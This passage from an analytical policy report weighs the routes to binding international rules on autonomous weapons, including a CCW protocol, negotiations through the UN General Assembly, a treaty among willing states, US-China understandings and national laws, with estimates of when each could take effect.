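The CCW's advantage is that its expert group already has a text. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the report of September 2026 "the floor" rather than the ceiling, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). Its disadvantage is the consensus rule. Belgium warned in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would "significantly weaken" confidence in the CCW, as Løvold reports, but the parties then adopted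 a mandate that does not promise a treaty.

Russia may be the only government determined to prevent one there. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarizes a Guardian report in which diplomats said that Russia was filibustering at the Review Conference while American delegates looked for wording everyone could accept. A change in Russian policy would therefore help, but it might also force the United States to state an objection that Russia's obstruction has so far made unnecessary.

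It is harder to say which states would join a treaty. The Future of Life Institute says the more than 70 states that are ready to negotiate would accept talks on a legally binding instrument. But the states' 2025 joint statement, which appears in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), mentions only "an instrument". According to Bot Mutiny, China, Iran and Ukraine supported or would consider a new protocol, while Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement. A month earlier, France and Germany had joined the call for a strict negotiating mandate, so even a state that is ready to negotiate may not ratify a treaty.

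### When a protocol would bind anyone

Suppose the group finishes its text in 2028, every party accepts that it should be binding, and the annual meeting adopts it as a protocol on 24 November that year. Under the CCW's rule, the protocol would take effect six months after the twentieth state gave notice of its consent.

Governments took more than two years to reach twenty consents for each of the last two new protocols. They adopted the ban on blinding lasers on 13 October 1995, and it entered into force on 30 July 1998, about 33½ months later. The protocol on explosive remnants of war took about 35½ months, from 28 November 2003 to 12 November 2006. If a protocol on autonomous weapons took as long, it would enter into force between September and November 2031.

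The protocol could take effect sooner, in May 2030, if twenty of the 66 parties that are ready to negotiate completed their national procedures within a year. If the group instead recommended in 2028 only that the parties start formal negotiations, and they finished at the next Review Conference, normally due in 2031, the protocol would take effect in late 2034, based on the earlier intervals.

These dates apply only to the first twenty states. Any state that joins later is bound six months after it gives notice. The United States, for example, did not join the laser protocol until 2009. The states that build most autonomous weapons could therefore remain outside a protocol for years after it took effect.

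Treaties negotiated outside the CCW have often entered into force sooner, although they required more states to ratify.

| Agreement | Ratifications needed | Time from adoption to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Landmines, 1997 | 40 | About 17 months |
| Arms trade, 2013 | 50 | About 21 months |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | 30 | 26 months |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 (CCW) | 20 | About 33 months |
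| Explosive remnants of war, 2003 (CCW) | 20 | About 35 months |
| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | 50 | About 42 months |

The number of ratifications required explains little of this difference. The landmine campaign kept pressing governments to ratify quickly, while the two CCW protocols attracted less public attention. Supporters of a protocol on autonomous weapons could shorten the wait by preparing national legislation before 2028.

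### Moving the talks to New York

The General Assembly voted in December 2016 to open negotiations on the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and a UN conference adopted the treaty the following July. On the same schedule, a vote in December 2027 could produce a treaty on autonomous weapons by July 2028, before the Geneva mandate ends.

The General Assembly in New York is also open to governments that cannot take part fully in the CCW talks in Geneva. Egypt, for example, wants negotiations with a fixed end date but is not a CCW party. Bot Mutiny reports that on the last day of the Review Conference, Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair because non-members were excluded from the closed talks. A treaty made by the Assembly could also cover police use of autonomous weapons, whereas the CCW deals with armed conflict.

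The votes for this are less certain than they appear. In October 2026, 163 states called for negotiations, but they wanted them in the CCW. When 96 states met in New York in May 2025 to discuss autonomous weapons, most considered the CCW the best forum for the time being, according to Bruun and colleagues. They expected the appeal of other forums to depend on whether the Geneva group could agree on how to continue. The new mandate is just enough agreement to give cautious governments a reason to stay in the CCW until 2028.

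### A treaty among willing states

Governments could also negotiate outside the UN, as they did for the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Løvold concludes from the Review Conference that states serious about the subject will now have to negotiate elsewhere. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who took part in negotiating earlier treaties, told the Guardian that 15 months is enough time to negotiate a treaty. If a host invited governments in March 2027 and they kept to that schedule, they could adopt a text in June 2028. At the pace of the landmine and cluster munition treaties, it would enter into force between late 2029 and August 2030, at least a year before a protocol that followed the earlier CCW timetable.

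Austria is an obvious candidate to host. Its foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, said in September 2026 that Austria was ready to work with "all states willing to move from deliberation to negotiation". However, she was calling for talks in the CCW and did not announce a separate process. Regional groups in Latin America and Africa have also issued joint statements calling for regulation, according to *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* by Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research group.

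Treaty supporters considered this option after the 2021 Review Conference. Amnesty International UK reported that campaigners suggested a separate process modelled on the landmine treaty, and Fortune (2021) reported that some observers thought the failure in Geneva could be the best opportunity in years. No government opened treaty negotiations elsewhere in the next five years, so Russia and the United States have grounds to doubt that the supporters will negotiate elsewhere this time.

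Critics expect such a treaty to leave out the main producers. Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, who supports international rules, said the rules must assure states that restraint will not undermine their "legitimate security interests". A treaty without Russia could hardly give that assurance to Poland or Finland, which have just left the landmine treaty. A treaty without the main producers would still bind its members and might discourage exports.

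### Human control of nuclear weapons and the American-Chinese talks

An agreement among the nuclear powers would need far fewer participants. Four of them, including China and the United States, have already made a political commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, which the REAIM process's expert commission wanted to make binding. The agreement might work with little inspection, because a government that cheated by letting software launch its missiles would gain little and take on much of the risk itself.

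A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may see this differently. Russia reportedly keeps a Soviet-era system called Perimeter, which can pass on launch orders if an attack destroys the command structure. In most accounts, a small crew still makes the final decision, but other governments cannot check this. An agreement would also not cover conventional weapons, including the drones under discussion in Geneva.

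China and the United States discussed military AI at the highest level in 2026, with modest results. Trump left Beijing in May without an understanding on AI, according to The Guardian's *Trump Leaves China Without Breakthroughs on Iran, Taiwan or AI* (2026). The two governments may have been trying to solve different problems. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, cited in an analysis by the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026), argued that China worried mainly about falling further behind the United States. Washington spoke more about catastrophic misuse, such as AI-assisted biological weapons.

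Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, in the same week as the Review Conference. On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Using the administration's preferred term "SI", for superintelligence, he said that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*).

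His description sets two limits. Humans should be involved in "any" military decision that such a system makes, but the prohibition on autonomy applies only to "major" actions. Bessent did not define "major" or "involved". A missile barrage on a port would presumably be major, while a drone choosing one truck to attack might not be. "Involved" could mean approving each target or only starting the operation.

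*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. US delegates in Geneva mentioned the presidents' discussions but remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty. The understanding covers more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, and the two countries reached it while competing over the same technology. But until they publish a common text, other governments cannot tell what either country promised.

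### National law

A country can pass a national law without any other country's consent. Belgium banned landmines in 1995 and cluster munitions in 2006, each about two years before governments adopted a treaty. It was one of the seven states that proposed negotiating a protocol on autonomous weapons in 2027, so it might act early again. A parliament could ban its army from buying weapons that choose human targets, or refuse export licences for them. Courts and auditors could then enforce the rule, which they cannot do with any REAIM text.

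A national law would restrict a country's own forces while leaving its rivals free, and a later government could repeal it. Executive policies are even easier to change. In October 2024 the Biden administration prohibited using AI to get around existing procedures for launching nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. A president can revoke that instruction without asking Congress.

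American policy on other military AI has since moved towards faster adoption. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an article from the Canadian think tank CIGI, cites the 2025 National Security Strategy, which promises American dominance in autonomous weapons, and a January 2026 Pentagon memo on accelerating AI. National laws are therefore most likely in countries that already want a treaty. A national law would matter more if a large arms exporter such as South Korea or Turkey adopted it.

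### Guterres's framework for AI risks

On 23 November 2026, two days after the Review Conference ended, Guterres called for a global framework to manage the risks of AI. He was speaking in Barbados at an AI safety summit organised by the UN and the Barbadian government. He wanted member states to develop the framework within a year and back it with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

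Military use does not appear among the proposed contents, which allAfrica (2026) lists in a UN News report:

- shared safety measures
- common approaches to testing
- safeguards and standards
- basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- help for countries in putting these into practice

At the same summit, Guterres again supported a ban on autonomous weapons, calling it "absolutely unacceptable" for a machine to choose whom to kill. The next day, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he told the Security Council that AI-enabled targeting was being tested in wars, and again urged governments to start negotiating a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. He was thus asking for two separate agreements, a framework on AI risks and a weapons treaty.

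The list does not expressly exclude armed forces, and a common method for testing models could help a defence ministry. But Guterres told the Security Council that governments should cooperate through the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI, and the General Assembly has excluded military uses from the work of both. A framework from these bodies would probably exclude military uses too. The one-year deadline also falls almost eleven months after Guterres leaves office, and the United States has rejected global governance of AI even for civilian uses.

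### Estimates of the time left

Warnings that time is running out for binding rules rarely include a calculation of how much is left. In a 2015 open letter published by the Future of Life Institute, AI and robotics researchers wrote that autonomous weapons were feasible within "years, not decades". They expected an arms race once any major military power pushed ahead, because the weapons would need no rare materials and would become cheap to mass-produce. They were estimating when the weapons would arrive, not when rules would become useless. Guterres's 2026 deadline was a political target, and he did not argue that a treaty would become impossible in 2027.

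More recent judgements differ on how late it is to make rules. In March 2026 Robert in den Bosch, who then chaired the expert group, warned that waiting could leave states almost too late to act. Brazil's delegate told the Review Conference that the weapons were already in use and governments were late in making rules. Activists cited by ABC News said drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflict zones, but armies had not introduced them widely. If they are right, rules could still come before most armies depend on such weapons.

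Robin Geiss, the director of the UN's disarmament research institute, told an audience in Beijing that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic in the present political climate, the South China Morning Post reported, although countries broadly agreed that humans must keep control over the use of force. He was speaking about all military AI, a much broader subject than autonomous weapons, and his judgement could change if relations between the major powers improved.

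Guterres's remarks illustrate why the estimates differ. In Barbados he said the capacity to weaponise AI was concentrated in two countries and a small number of companies. A day later he said AI-enabled military capabilities were within reach of armed groups as well as states. Both statements can be true, because very few companies can train the most advanced models, while many workshops can put recognition software on a drone. An agreement between China and the United States might be enough to limit uses that depend on those models. For cheap drones, the time left to agree on binding rules depends on dozens of producers and may be much shorter.

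How long binding rules remain practical also depends on how quickly armies replace their equipment. Suppose an army buys a tenth of its large uncrewed aircraft each year and keeps each one for ten years. If it starts buying an autonomous model in 2027 and a protocol binds it in late 2031, about half the fleet will already be of that model. But an army at war uses up small attack drones within months, so almost all of those it flies in 2032 will have been made after the protocol took effect. Manufacturers could also disable the forbidden function in older aircraft with a software update. Tactics and training would be harder to change, especially if soldiers had come to rely on drones that no longer needed a pilot.

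### Signs that the window is narrowing or widening

Some events in the next two years would be real evidence that binding rules had become more likely:

- Russia lets the word "prohibitions" back into the expert group's draft by September 2027.
- The CCW parties give the group clearly more than ten meeting days in 2028.
- Britain, Japan, South Korea or Turkey commits itself to a binding instrument.
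- China and the United States publish an agreed text that defines a "major" military action.
- A government outside the existing circle of treaty supporters, particularly one that produces drones, attends negotiations in New York or at a separate conference.

Other developments would suggest that binding rules are becoming less likely. Armies might begin to buy large numbers of drones that normally choose their own targets, rather than following one the pilot has picked. The Pentagon might drop its requirement for human judgement over the use of force. A government that now supports a treaty might withdraw its support because a hostile neighbour had deployed the weapons, much as Russia's neighbours abandoned the landmine treaty. In Geneva, a procedural dispute that used up the March session would be an early warning, since the group has only ten days of meetings in 2027.

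Another large majority in the General Assembly would be weak evidence of progress toward binding rules, because more than 160 states have voted for resolutions on autonomous weapons three years in a row without changing Russia's position. Opinion polls are also weak evidence. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute, 94% of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons, Løvold reports, but Britain preferred a non-binding agreement in November. A British commitment to a binding treaty would be much stronger evidence, particularly if the government kept to it after seeing which weapons the draft would prohibit.
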